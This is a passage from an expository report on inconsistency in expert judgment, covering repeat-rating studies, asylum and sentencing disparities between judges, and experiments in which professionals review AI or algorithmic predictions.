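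When fingerprint examiners changed their decision on reviewing the same comparison again, the change was usually into or out of an intermediate category such as "inconclusive". An employee who must either pay or refuse a claim has no such category, so the same small shift in judgment reverses the outcome for the claimant.

The share of borderline cases also affects the reversal rate. The researchers chose difficult pairs, so 14 percent is not the rate at which examiners change their minds in ordinary casework. An office whose flags are mostly clear-cut would find fewer reversals even if its reviewers were no more consistent than these examiners.

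### Pathologists and software estimators

Kahneman and colleagues cited a correlation of 0.61 between pathologists' first and second ratings of the severity of the same biopsies, and *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) repeats it. The blogger Jason Collins checked the paper that Kahneman's team had cited and read the figure as 0.63. The discrepancy matters much less than the fact that none of these accounts gives the number of pathologists, the number of biopsies or the interval between ratings.

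A correlation also doesn't show how often a diagnosis changed. A pathologist who rated every biopsy one point higher the second time would still have a correlation of 1. If the ratings were about equally spread out on both occasions, a correlation of 0.61 means that about 39 percent of the variance in a pathologist's ratings was occasion noise.

The second figure, 71 percent, is how much a software developer's two estimates for the same task differed on average. It comes from *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, by Grimstad and Jørgensen. They paid seven experienced developers to estimate the hours they would need for each of 60 programming tasks, in three sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, which gave 42 pairs of estimates.

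The 71 percent is a mean, although Collins calls it a median, and the median was 50 percent. Both figures measure how far the larger estimate exceeds the smaller, so 10 hours and 15 hours differ by 50 percent. On the noise index, the mean gap is 44 percent. One developer estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30 for the same task, and every developer at least doubled or halved at least one estimate.

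The same index gives an average gap of 63 percent between two developers' first estimates. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because each developer was estimating their own working time and might have planned to build something different. It is harder to justify a developer's disagreement with their own earlier estimate.

Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's study of seven developers, the one with the smallest median gap between estimates of the same task, 11 percent, had missed the actual hours by a median of 81 percent in an earlier experiment. The study was too small to establish whether consistent estimators are generally more accurate.

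### People who label data for AI

Developers train AI models on people's judgments of text, and a few studies from 2026 checked whether the same people would give the same judgments again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two AI answers they would rather receive, then repeated the exercise three days later. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent). Weak preferences were less stable, as difficult fingerprint decisions were. When people had originally found one answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 comparisons (59 percent), compared with 34 of 46 (74 percent) for the rest. The researchers dropped the weak preferences when they used the data to test models.

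Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes a more orderly inconsistency. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence but started one step apart. The study had only one reader, but an employee who reviews the same flag twice could similarly notice the same facts both times and put them in different categories.

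*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that in the most widely used collections of ratings, the same person seldom rates an output twice. The paper draws on PRISM, a collection that does contain some repeats. One person scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The paper sorts 44 such inconsistencies by probable cause, but it doesn't report how many repeated ratings were consistent, so it gives no reversal rate.

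Evidence on content moderation is even scarcer. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) states that no earlier hate speech labelling project was known to have checked whether labellers gave the same item the same label twice.

### Memory of the first answer

Grimstad and Jørgensen left at least a month between repeated tasks and mixed them with 48 tasks that appeared only once, to keep developers from remembering and copying their first estimates. They assumed that this worked. The annotators who compared AI answers repeated their comparisons after only three days and may have remembered their first choices, so the 68 percent figure may overstate how stable their preferences were.

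The fingerprint study gives a rough idea of how much memory affects repeated decisions. Before comparing two prints, examiners decided whether the latent print was good enough to identify someone. They changed this decision 7.8 percent of the time when they saw the print again within hours or days, typically after a week, and 10.3 percent of the time after seven months. If memory explains the whole gap, examiners were repeating a remembered answer in about a quarter of the early repeats. The true share could be smaller, because examiners' skills or standards may have changed over seven months.

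Copying on that scale would distort an audit of overrides. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 30 percent of flags, and each would reverse 20 percent of their own decisions if they remembered none of the cases. Occasion noise is then two-thirds of the total. If they recognise a quarter of the repeats and copy their earlier answers, they will reverse only 15 percent, and occasion noise will seem to be half of the total. The auditor will mistake some of each reviewer's inconsistency for stable differences between the reviewers.

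A longer interval reduces this problem but leaves more time for learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how annotators' competence developed by having them label the same texts before and after a long annotation task. A changed label in that design may be an improvement. An auditor can check for learning by seeing whether reviewers' changes mostly go in the same direction. If a reviewer changes ten refusals to payments and no payments to refusals, a new standard is a more likely explanation than random inconsistency.

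### Food inspectors on the same visit

An inspector can't judge the same kitchen twice in the same condition, because the food and the staff change. Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports a trial in King County, Washington, that used pairs of inspectors instead. The county randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to a peer review programme. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week visiting restaurants and other food businesses with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair took turns leading the inspection, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences.

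*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that in 60 percent of joint inspections, the two health inspectors cited major items of the health code differently, sometimes after agreeing about the risk to food. In one restaurant, both saw a Caesar salad dressing made with raw eggs but disagreed about whether it was a violation.

Inspectors disagreed far less often on any single item. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, analysed 378 joint inspections, each covering 52 items. Even on the most contested items, the two inspectors differed only about 14 percent of the time. If disagreements on the 52 items were independent, a rate of 1.7 percent per item would be enough to produce at least one difference in 60 percent of inspections. The 60 percent is therefore not comparable with a disagreement rate for overrides, where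 the reviewer makes one decision per case.

Joint visits include some, but not all, of the evidence-gathering that a frozen file leaves out. Ho mentions an inspector who habitually asked managers to take apart their meat slicers, which can hide contamination. When he led a visit, his partner saw inside the slicer too. A partner visiting alone might not have asked, and so might have missed the contamination. Two inspectors who visited separately could therefore disagree more than these pairs did.

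Ho measured the programme's effect by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations recorded by 17 to 19 percent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so differences between inspectors appeared to shrink as the lenient ones became stricter. Ho treats the extra citations as better detection. This is plausible because lenient inspectors had probably been overlooking real problems, but nobody independently checked whether each citation was justified.

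The county also used the joint visits to identify confusing rules, write guidance and train the participants in weekly sessions. The trial tested all of this together, so it can't show whether the visits would have worked without the training. Ho and Elias report that inspectors still differed substantially after the programme. The county later designed its restaurant ratings to compare businesses within the same postal area, partly because restaurants in the same area tended to have the same inspector.

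## Randomly assigned cases in asylum and criminal courts

A judge who denies many asylum claims may be strict or may have been assigned weak cases. Many courts assign cases roughly at random, which helps separate the two explanations. No two judges decide the same live case, but over hundreds of cases each should get a similar mix of strong and weak ones. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the judges.

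A judge's grant rate can differ from the court's average by chance, and the difference tends to shrink as the judge decides more cases. If a court grants 40 percent of asylum claims, a typical judge who decides 100 claims will usually grant between 30 and 50 percent of them, and one who decides 1,000 will usually grant between 37 and 43 percent.

Studies of randomly assigned cases use real decisions, which avoids the main weakness of the sentencing experiments of 1974 and 1981, where the sentences were never carried out. But none of the judges in the studies below was checking an algorithm, so the results apply to reviewers of algorithms only by analogy. The closest analogy is federal sentencing under guidelines, because judges received a calculated range that they could follow or, for limited reasons, depart from.

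### Asylum decisions within one court

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions from every level of the US asylum system. The data included about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview people applying on their own initiative, and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, who hear cases referred by those officers and cases of people facing deportation. Applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. The judge decides whether the applicant's account would meet this standard and whether it is true, sometimes with only the applicant's testimony as evidence.

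Administrators in each immigration court assigned new cases to judges to even out their workloads, without regard to the cases' merits. The researchers compared judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country between January 2000 and August 2004. They removed most cases of detained applicants and left out judges with fewer than 50 cases from that country.

| Court and applicants | Court average | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Share of judges labelled outliers |
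|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% | 14% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% | 28% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% | 45% |
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% | 50% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 cases, so if both had granted asylum at the typical rate, each would usually have granted between 27 and 45 percent. If the two Miami judges had decided the same 100 Colombian claims at their usual rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83.

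The last column is less reliable because it makes courts with high grant rates look more consistent than they are. It counts judges whose grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below their court's average. No judge in New York could have been counted as too generous to Albanian applicants, because that would have required granting more than 100 percent of their claims.

The same problem affects the comparison of asylum offices. About 7 percent of officers were outliers in an office that granted 72 percent of Chinese claims, compared with 60 percent of officers in an office that granted 15 percent. In the second office, an officer who granted a quarter of Chinese claims counted as an outlier. The researchers also included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases, and chance alone would make about a quarter of officers with that many cases outliers in the second office. But chance can't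 explain why one officer there granted none of 273 Chinese cases.

Supervisors in these offices reviewed officers' decisions before releasing them. In the second office, this clearly didn't make the officers consistent.

Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence because applicants choose where to live. Orlando's immigration court granted 76 percent of Chinese claims and Atlanta's granted 7 percent, but applicants in Orlando may have had better claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason to expect this. Applicants with a lawyer or other representative also won far more often, 46 percent of the time compared with 16 percent for those without. Representation can't explain much of the gap between two judges in one court, though, because the court doesn't send represented applicants to particular judges.

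Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals, not quotas for asylum grants. They pointed out that a judge far from the average may be the one deciding correctly. According to *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the *Stanford Law Review* asked the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky to respond, and he also warned against drastic remedies.

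Sean Rehaag, a law professor, found similar differences in Canada. His *Troubling Patterns in Canadian Refugee Adjudication* (2008) reports that some members of the country's refugee board accepted nearly every claim they heard in 2006, while others accepted very few. The board doesn't assign claims purely at random, because some members specialise in particular countries. Rehaag therefore had to adjust for claimants' countries of origin, but this is less convincing than random assignment because claims from one country can still differ in strength.

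In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations* (2012), Rehaag studied a later stage, at which a single judge of Canada's Federal Court decides from written submissions whether to hear a challenge to a refused refugee claim. Between 2005 and 2010, one judge allowed about 1 percent of these challenges to proceed and another allowed 78 percent.

### US immigration judges in 2025 and 2026

The differences found in *Refugee Roulette* have persisted. The nonprofit research group TRAC publishes each US immigration judge's record over about six years. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) reported a similar gap in San Francisco, with denial rates from 1.3 to 91.6 percent.

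These figures are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because TRAC's reports on individual judges count other forms of protection as grants. One judge granted asylum in 5 of 380 cases and other protection in 87, so the judge's reported grant rate is 24.2 percent, although only 1.3 percent of the applicants got asylum.

Some judges also hear more cases of detained people, who nearly always lose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Philadelphia's court had denied asylum to about 99 percent of detained applicants since fiscal year 2000, compared with 58 percent of those never detained. Detained applicants have much less time to collect evidence. A judge with a mostly detained caseload would look harsh even if any colleague would have decided those cases the same way.

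The biggest problem is that the national asylum grant rate changed during the six years. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) shows that it fell from over 50 percent earlier in President Biden's term to 32 percent at the end of the term and 5.5 percent in June 2026. A judge who decided most of their cases in the earlier years and one who joined in 2026 could have grant rates 45 percentage points apart even if each was typical of the time.

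The pool of judges also changed. TRAC counted 279 judges who resigned or were fired during fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38 percent of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* says the president removed judges with high grant rates. EOIR (2026), the agency that runs the immigration courts, announced it had hired more than 300 permanent judges in fiscal 2026, its highest annual total.

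New staff don't account for the whole fall. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The typical increase was about 30 percentage points. This could reflect changes in the law or pressure on judges, which Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen describe in *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) attributes the higher denial rates mainly to two rule changes for people who arrived at the Mexican border, the first of which dates from the Biden administration. The law may change again, because the Supreme Court will soon consider whether some of the Trump administration's changes deny people due process (Romo, *Trump effectively ended asylum*, 2026).

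Published rates also depend on what the analyst counts. Fitzpatrick and colleagues give a national approval rate of 2.1 percent for 2026 so far, less than half of TRAC's figure for June.

To compare judges fairly in these conditions, a researcher would need judges who sat in the same court in the same months and drew from the same pool of cases. Even then, smaller gaps between judges wouldn't prove that they agreed on which applicants deserve asylum. If two judges each granted 5 percent of the same set of claims, they would disagree on at most 10 percent of the set, even if they never granted the same claim. EOIR says its new judges are committed to deciding cases "uniformly", but judges could also decide uniformly by refusing every claim.

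### What equal averages hide

Suppose two judges each hear 100 asylum claims, half about political persecution and half about religious persecution. One judge grants all the political claims and none of the religious ones, and the other does the reverse. If they heard the same claims, they would disagree on all 100. A random-assignment study would find no difference between them, because both grant 50 percent.

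Another two judges grant 40 and 60 percent of the same 100 claims. The more generous judge grants every claim that the stricter one does, so they disagree on only 20 claims. But the study would report a gap of 20 percentage points and treat them as the less consistent pair.

The difference between two judges' grant rates is only the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree. Two judges who each grant 50 percent of claims could disagree on anywhere from none to all of them. Comparing grant rates therefore detects level noise but misses most pattern noise. It also misses occasion noise, because a judge who tossed a coin for every claim would have a steady grant rate of about 50 percent.

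Researchers can measure some of the pattern noise by comparing judges on one type of case at a time. In one of the asylum offices in *Refugee Roulette*, only about one officer in eleven was an outlier for applicants from all the main countries combined, but 15 of 39 were outliers for Indian applicants. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that these officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud there was among Indian applicants. Splitting cases this way requires a recorded fact such as nationality, so it can't show whether one judge distrusts applicants who hesitate while another distrusts those who sound rehearsed.

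Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, call gaps between judges' average sentences the "tip of the iceberg" of the disparity found when judges sentence identical cases. The 1974 and 1981 experiments support this, since level noise was less than half of the total noise in both. It is less true of the most extreme asylum judges. If one judge grants 5 percent of claims and another grants 88 percent, they can disagree on at most 93 percent of the same claims, and the difference in their averages accounts for 83 of those percentage points.

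### Sentencing before and after the guidelines

In 1984, Congress created a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges, mainly to reduce differences between their sentences. The guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, then looks up the two scores in a grid of 258 boxes. Each box gives a range of prison terms, with the top no more than 25 percent above the bottom. A judge could go outside the range only if the prosecutor certified that the defendant had helped in another prosecution, or if the case was unusual in a way the guidelines hadn't adequately considered.

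Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges before and after the federal sentencing guidelines, using 77,201 cases from 26 court offices. To check that the offices had assigned cases at random, they first interviewed court clerks about their methods. Some courts drew judges' names from a deck of cards shuffled in the dark. They also tested whether judges in the same office received similar shares of drug, fraud and violent cases, and dropped the offices that failed. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero because the random assignment covered all cases, including those that didn't end in conviction.

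The measure was the expected gap between two judges' average sentences, as a share of the office's average. If the office's average is 30 months and two judges average 27 and 33, the gap is 6 months, or 20 percent.

Comparing judges' average sentences directly would have exaggerated the gap between them, because prison terms vary so much that a judge who happens to get a few very serious cases will look harsh. In 1986–87, the raw averages implied a typical gap of about 31 percent. Anderson and colleagues then simulated identical judges by giving each one a random selection of the office's sentences, and still found a gap of about 24 percent. After using a statistical model to allow for this chance variation, they estimated the true gap at 17 percent, or 4.9 months.

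Under the guidelines, the gap fell to 11 percent in 1988–93. Given the margin of error, the fall could have been anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. In months, the gap shrank less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence had risen from 29 months to 35.

The guidelines may not explain all of the drop in differences between judges. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 didn't fall under them, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that the mandatory minimum sentences Congress introduced for drug crimes in 1986 contributed substantially. The study covers the sentences judges announced, not the time people served. Before the guidelines, parole boards used a similar grid to decide when to release prisoners, which may already have reduced differences in time served.

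Hofer and colleagues also found that the guidelines reduced differences between judges, and called the success "modest but meaningful". Some types of cases showed no improvement, others improved only in some cities, and some regional differences grew, especially in drug trafficking cases. In a 1998 draft of their study, which Anderson and colleagues cite, the judge's identity explained 2.3 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.1 percent in 1994–95.

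Those percentages look small partly because real crimes range from minor frauds to offences that carry decades in prison. Anderson and colleagues argue that a factor can explain little of the variation and still have a large effect, as education does on wages. The other 98 or 99 percent also includes any pattern noise and occasion noise, so not all of it is due to differences between cases.

#### Discretion moves to prosecutors

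Limiting judges' discretion gives more influence to the people who make decisions earlier in a case. A prosecutor can choose a charge with a ten-year minimum or one with a five-year minimum. An undercover agent can decide how much of a drug to buy from a suspect, and the quantity helps determine the sentence. Before the guidelines, a judge who thought a prosecutor had been too harsh could compensate with a lighter sentence.

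Prosecutors differed widely in how they used this power. Judges could reduce a defendant's sentence for helping the prosecution only if a prosecutor requested it. In 1994, defendants received these reductions in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. Some of that gap may reflect different crimes, but the policies also differed. In Connecticut, a committee had to approve each request.

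Studies that compare judges can't detect inconsistency among prosecutors. Random assignment gives each judge in an office a similar mix of harsh and lenient prosecutors, so the prosecutors' differences cancel out in the judges' averages. A benefit office could have the same problem if it gave its reviewers strict rules for overriding flags but let the employees who prepare the files choose which facts to include. The reviewers would agree with each other more, but claimants' results would depend more on who had prepared the file.

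#### Uniformity can hide relevant differences

Guidelines can also make judges treat different people alike. Hofer and colleagues give the example of an offender who cares for young children. Many people would see that as a reason not to send the offender to prison, although a childless offender who committed the same crime might find the leniency unfair. If a rule stops every judge from considering children, judges no longer differ on this point, whether or not the rule is just.

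Anderson and colleagues warn against treating their result as a simple vindication of the guidelines. They measured how much a sentence depended on the judge, but sentences that didn't depend on the judge at all could still all be wrong. Critics also argued that the guidelines had narrowed the gap between judges mainly by removing lenient sentences.

#### Later differences between judges

The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing* reports large differences between judges in fiscal years 2007 to 2011. In northern Texas, judges' median drug sentences ranged from 60 to 160 months, compared with 52 to 64 months in Minnesota. In eastern Virginia they ranged from 30 to 120 months, but some of that gap was between cities, since the medians ranged from 30 to 87 months in Alexandria and from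 79.5 to 120 months in Norfolk.

TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* avoids this problem by comparing judges in the same courthouse. It covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the judges' highest and lowest median sentences were at least 16 months apart. In seven they were identical. Philadelphia had the widest range among the big cities, from no prison time to 64 months.

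These ranges don't show whether differences between judges grew after 2005, because TRAC reports the gap between the two most extreme judges, while Anderson and colleagues estimated the gap between two typical judges. Philadelphia's 64-month range covers 23 judges. If their median sentences followed a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by about 19 months. TRAC also doesn't correct for chance, and it includes judges with as few as 50 sentences.

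Identical or nearly identical medians can be misleading too. Rhode Island's two judges both had a median drug sentence of 60 months, and the four in central Illinois were all within half a month of 120. Five and ten years are the standard mandatory minimums for federal drug crimes, so Congress may have produced much of this agreement. Judges with the same median may also disagree about which defendants should get the longer sentences.

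### Meals, temperature and the order of cases

Researchers have looked for occasion noise in court records by testing whether an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, changes decisions. This works only if that factor is unrelated to which cases come up.

The best-known example is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero at its end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. Many people concluded that judges refuse parole when they are hungry or tired.

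But the order of the cases wasn't random. In *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had lawyers.

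*The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offers another explanation for the fall in favourable rulings over a session. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the fall without any effect of hunger. Meals may still have some influence, but its size can't be determined from the original figures, and a drop from 65 percent to nearly zero is implausibly large for hunger alone.

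The evidence on temperature is weaker still and does not establish it as a cause of noise in asylum decisions. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, analysed about 207,000 US immigration cases from 2000 to 2004 and reported that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced the grant rate by 6.55 percent. Spamann (2022) rechecked the data in a comment in the same journal and found errors. Correcting them cut the estimate by two-thirds and made it indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign, and the larger sample ruled out an effect of the size originally reported.

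There is better evidence that the order of asylum cases affects decisions. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous case. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. A judge who has just granted two claims may think a third valid claim is unlikely and look harder for reasons to refuse.

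This pattern can also arise from arithmetic. If a judge grants 5 of 10 claims, then setting aside any one grant leaves 4 grants among the other 9 claims, or 44 percent. A researcher who compares that with the judge's overall 50 percent will see a tendency to alternate even if the order is random. Chen and colleagues chose their statistical controls to account for this bias. They could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak because it follows a strong one. Either way, the previous applicant's case would be affecting the next applicant's result, which is occasion noise.

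Even if the estimate is right, case order matters far less than the choice of judge, since its effect is 3.3 percentage points and the gap between the two Miami judges is 83. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, also used machine learning to predict the outcomes of US asylum cases early on, which would be impossible if the outcomes depended mainly on what happened on the day of the hearing. But case order is only one source of occasion noise, and the total can't be measured from court records because no judge in them decides the same case twice.

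## Experiments on people who review algorithmic output

Reviewers usually agree with one another more when they see an algorithm's output. Whether they agree on the right answer depends largely on whether the output was right. The evidence is direct, because participants in these experiments saw an algorithm's output and could give a different answer. But they worked on test cases, where a mistake harmed nobody.

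### Advice and agreement

In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 643 people estimated the prices of the same 30 apartments on New York's Upper West Side from facts such as floor area and monthly fees. They had practised on ten other apartments and seen the real prices of those. They then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways:

- One group looked at each apartment again without help.
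- A second group did the same but also saw a statistical model's prediction of the price.
- A third group compared 15 random pairs of apartments.
- A fourth group compared 15 pairs that an algorithm picked because the person had ranked the two apartments differently from how most people would.
- A fifth group saw pairs picked in the same way, along with a message that most people would rank them differently.

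The researchers measured inconsistency as the distance between a person's estimate and the average estimate for that apartment, and error as the distance between the person's estimate and the listing price.

| Type of review | Estimates changed | Average fall in inconsistency | Average fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $2,271 | $7,564 |
| One by one, with machine advice | 67% | $122,188 | $104,863 |
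| Random pairs | 29% | −$7,773 | $422 |
| Chosen pairs | 39% | $26,486 | $33,132 |
| Chosen pairs, with message | 43% | $26,314 | $28,054 |

Neither unaided review nor random pairs made a significant difference to consistency or accuracy. The other three methods improved both, machine advice much more than the chosen pairs. Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups' averages as a multiple of the typical spread within the groups, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. Compared with unaided review, machine advice had a d of 0.70 for consistency and 0.53 for accuracy. The chosen pairs had values between 0.13 and 0.16.

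The chosen pairs did much better on a different measure, whether people agreed on which of two apartments cost more. Disagreement with the majority's ranking fell by about 7 percentage points with the pairs and 7.5 with the advice. Someone who prices every apartment too low can still rank them all correctly, so the pairs probably reduced pattern noise and left most of the level noise.

An office that doesn't know the right answers could still use chosen pairs, because the algorithm that picks them learns only from other people's comparisons. But the algorithm sends reviewers back to the cases where they disagree with the majority. In a benefit office, the reviewer sent back could be the only employee who recognises an address as a hostel.

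Machine advice improved accuracy because the model was good, explaining about 86 percent of the variation in prices. In a pilot study on predicting reoffending, the advice was right only 58 percent of the time and had no significant effect on consistency. People agreed more on some cases and less on others, typically those where they had started with the right answer and the advice led some of them to change it.

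The participants were members of the public, and estate agents might have gained less from the advice. Everyone also made an estimate before seeing the advice, whereas many reviewers see an algorithm's output first. Nobody priced the apartments again weeks later, so the experiment can't show whether advice reduces occasion noise.

Recent medical imaging studies tested professionals. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) had 13 American physicians read 750 images with and without AI, at least 28 days apart. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested seven British radiologists on X-rays of children with a disease that makes bones brittle. The table also covers hip fractures (*Improving pediatric hip fracture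 detection using deep learning*), mammograms (*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*) and prostate scans (*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*).

| Images | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Fractures in brittle bones | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Children's hip fractures | 0.49 | 0.61 |
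| Mammograms, junior residents | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Mammograms, senior residents | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mammograms, consultants | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Prostate MRI | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The ultrasound figures are rank correlations and the rest are kappas, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The increases for mammograms are small enough to be due to chance. The prostate study is the clearest exception. Each of its six radiologists gave almost the same scores with the AI as without it, with kappas above 0.95, so the AI could do little to bring their scores closer together. The judges in the 1974 sentencing trial also mostly kept to their own judgment after reading a recommendation.

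Accuracy often rose along with agreement. With AI, the physicians who read the fetal ultrasounds detected 88.5 percent of abnormal findings, up from 54.2 percent, and correctly cleared 87.9 percent of normal images, up from 80.7 percent. Several of the study's authors work for the company that makes the tool.

The radiologists who read the brittle-bone X-rays improved with the AI's help even though it was less accurate than they were. The AI assessed 74.8 percent of examinations correctly, compared with 83.4 percent for the radiologists alone and 90.7 percent for the radiologists with AI. False alarms fell from about 59 per radiologist to 36, which accounted for most of the gain, but missed fractures rose from about 41 to 47 out of 206. The AI found none of the three fractures on one X-ray of a 15-year-old boy, and some radiologists withdrew fractures they had correctly marked. All seven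 radiologists read the images first without AI and then with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Radiologists who moved towards the AI

In a larger experiment, radiologists moved their assessments partway toward an AI's predictions but did not become more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each X-ray, the radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history gave radiologists information the AI lacked, because it included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the AI had been trained only on images. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

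Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18.3 percent closer to it, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Clinical history moved the estimates 4.0 percent closer to that verdict, which is a modest gain but good evidence that the radiologists' private information was useful.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have beaten 86 percent of them.

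The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Only 48 percent of the radiologists improved with AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. A hospital therefore couldn't use seniority or past performance to decide who should see the AI's output.

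Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while giving their own judgment nearly full weight. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

The second mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In an invented example, a disease affects 10 percent of patients, a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 60 percent, and the AI's prediction is 30 percent. Since 30 percent is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence of disease will raise the estimate above 60. But the AI's prediction is based on the same image and is lower than the radiologist's, which would normally be a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the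 AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

A noise audit wouldn't detect this error, because the error pushes radiologists in the same direction. The study's main measures compare each radiologist with the AI and the specialists, not with other radiologists. But people who all move part of the way towards the same number usually end up closer together, so agreement among the radiologists could well have risen without any gain in accuracy.

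Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

The ultrasound study shows more clearly what happens when the algorithm is wrong, as it was in 12 percent of cases. Physicians followed the AI 70 percent of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76 percent of the time when it raised a false alarm. If two physicians each independently followed a wrong output three-quarters of the time, they would both follow it in 56 percent of those cases and both reject it in 6 percent. They would agree 62 percent of the time, and nine-tenths of that agreement would be on the wrong answer.

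Not all of this is deference, because the physicians missed 46 percent of abnormal findings even without AI, and the abnormalities that the AI missed may have been unusually hard to see. To separate deference from difficulty, a researcher would have to compare each physician's two readings of the images that the AI got wrong.

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8, and the others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm, and then asked for the teacher's own grade.

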